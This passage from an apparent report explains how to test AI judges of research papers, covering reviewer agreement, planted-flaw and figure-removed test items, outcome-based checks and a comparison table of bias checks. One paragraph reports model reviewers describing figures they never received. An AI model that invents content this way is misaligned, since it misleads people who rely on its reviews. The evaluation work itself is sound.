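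One label per paper isn't enough either. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 and found that one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. If the three reviewers are equally reliable, a single rating has a reliability of about 0.15, and reaching 0.8 would take the average of about 22 reviewers per paper. On 99 of these papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.23 for a single human, although chance could just about explain the difference. An organiser who checked such a judge against one reviewer per paper could easily mistake the reviewer's errors for the judge's.

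It takes less work to choose papers on which several experts clearly agree. This gives reliable labels but makes the test easier, and a judge that passes may still be biased when papers are close in quality. The set also needs familiar and unfamiliar topics at each level of quality. If the better papers were mostly on familiar topics, a judge biased towards familiar work could score well without recognizing quality.

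The rest of the set should contain deliberately flawed papers, each paired with its sound original. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) describes how to produce them in bulk by inserting logical contradictions into conference papers. These items are easy to mark because the answer is known. Zubeldia and colleagues had three models decide whether a review had found a planted error, and the correlations between the models' decisions were 0.90 to 0.93. The correlations were 0.32 to 0.58 when the models had to decide, without an answer key, whether an objection to an unaltered paper was valid.

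The organiser should record the scores as well as the reviews. In the *PaperAnchor* test with five wrong numbers, the scores that Claude's Haiku and Sonnet models gave an unaltered paper varied by 3.8 to 4.8 points from one review to the next, and the models took off fewer points than that for the errors. The organiser therefore needs several scores for each version to detect a small penalty.

A paper with its figures removed is an even easier test item to prepare. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that model reviewers described figures they had never received. If a judge praises a missing graph, it is describing what such a paper usually contains, a direct sign that it relies on plausibility.

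Detecting a difference between topics takes a fairly large set of flawed papers. If a judge catches 60% of flaws in papers on familiar topics and 40% in papers on unfamiliar ones, an organiser would need nearly 100 flawed papers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The papers should also stay private, because a published set may end up in the next model's training data.

### Checking against outcomes

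Expert labels can't reveal a bias that the experts share, but the results of the research sometimes can. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and others by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before the work and the finished projects afterwards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives the average changes:

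| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | -1.05 | -0.01 |
| Excitement | -1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | -1.88 | -0.05 |
| Overall | -1.98 | -0.63 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored higher for effectiveness than the human ones, averaging 6.00 compared with 4.83. After the work was done, the AI ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference small enough to be chance. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the difference was statistically significant on each.

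Some change in the scores is natural, because reviewers of an idea have to guess the results that reviewers of a finished project can see. Ideas were assigned to researchers at random, so it is unlikely that weaker researchers got the AI ideas. A better explanation is that the AI ideas sounded more promising than they were. The system that wrote them started with 4,000 candidates per topic and chose among them in a tournament, and picking the most impressive of thousands tends to favour ideas that look better than they are. Since the reviewers were people, expert labels for untested proposals may contain the same error.

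An outcome check can also ask the judge to predict results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas for the same research goal and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Ordinary versions of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even when a system retrieved relevant papers for them. These models are now old, and training on past results can help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* found that small models trained this way matched or beat leading models.

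The results used in such training came from public leaderboards, which exist mainly for problems that many researchers already work on, so a judge could learn to predict them well and remain untested on unusual questions. Published results may also be in a model's training data, which is why Wen and colleagues included unpublished projects in their tests.

An organiser who tests only the ideas a judge ranks highly will never learn which good ideas it rejected. Kanke (2026) avoided this problem in *rTaste*. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven papers and ranked their own proposals, and a separate system attempted all of them. The models' first choices were better than random picks at matching the experiment that three AI auditors valued most, but they weren't shown to be better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. The auditors were models too, so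 they may have shared the proposers' preferences.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the most favourable result for models. It tested how well a model chooses experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model described each experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8, the coding agent in every run, carried it out and reported the result, which the model used to plan the next experiment. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor or 120 hours in total. Its final score came from test data the model never saw.

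For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each problem and measured how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

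This is strong evidence that a model can have good judgement about experiments, but it doesn't show that the same model can judge proposals well. In TasteVal, the model sees the result of each experiment and can correct a bad guess within hours, whereas a judge of proposals has to choose before seeing any results. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves, for their quick, checkable feedback, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can tell which problems are worth solving.

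Most research gives much slower feedback. A project may take a year and its influence may take several more to show. By then the organiser will probably have replaced the judge. The organiser can still test a new judge by comparing its rankings of old proposals with their outcomes, but only if the judge hasn't been exposed to those outcomes.

Outcomes are also a poor measure of importance. Suppose project A has a 90% chance of producing a result worth 1 unit, and project B has a 10% chance of producing one worth 50. Project B is worth more on average, 5 units compared with 0.9, but a judge rewarded for predicting success will learn to rate A higher. Someone still has to decide that B's result would be worth 50. Even comparing success rates takes a lot of data when projects rarely succeed. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 5% one would require about 435 projects in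 each group.

Testing a judge against what researchers later choose to work on can reward it for favouring popular topics, just as citation counts can. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with papers that appeared later, and warns that a close match doesn't imply high quality, since the community may have passed over a valuable direction.

The table compares the checks, including running each comparison in both orders.

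| Check | Bias it can catch | Bias it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders | Preference for the first or second position | Any preference about the papers themselves | Twice as many calls |
| Panel average | Quirks of individual models | Preferences the models share | One call per model for each paper |
| Consensus correction | A judge's departures from the other judges | Preferences most judges share | A full panel for training |
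| Step-by-step prompts | Some formatting bias, in some judges | Most of the formatting bias; untested for familiar topics | Slightly longer answers |
| Totals from criterion marks | Preferences that affect only the overall verdict | Preferences within the marks | Almost nothing |
| Expert-labelled papers | Departures from expert opinion, including by topic | Preferences the experts share | Several experts per paper |
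| Planted flaws | Failure to notice or penalise errors | Misjudged novelty or importance | Expert time to check the flaws, then cheap to repeat |
| Outcomes | Overrating of ideas that fail in practice, even if experts share it | Misjudged importance, and good ideas nobody tried | Hours for small experiments, years for most research |
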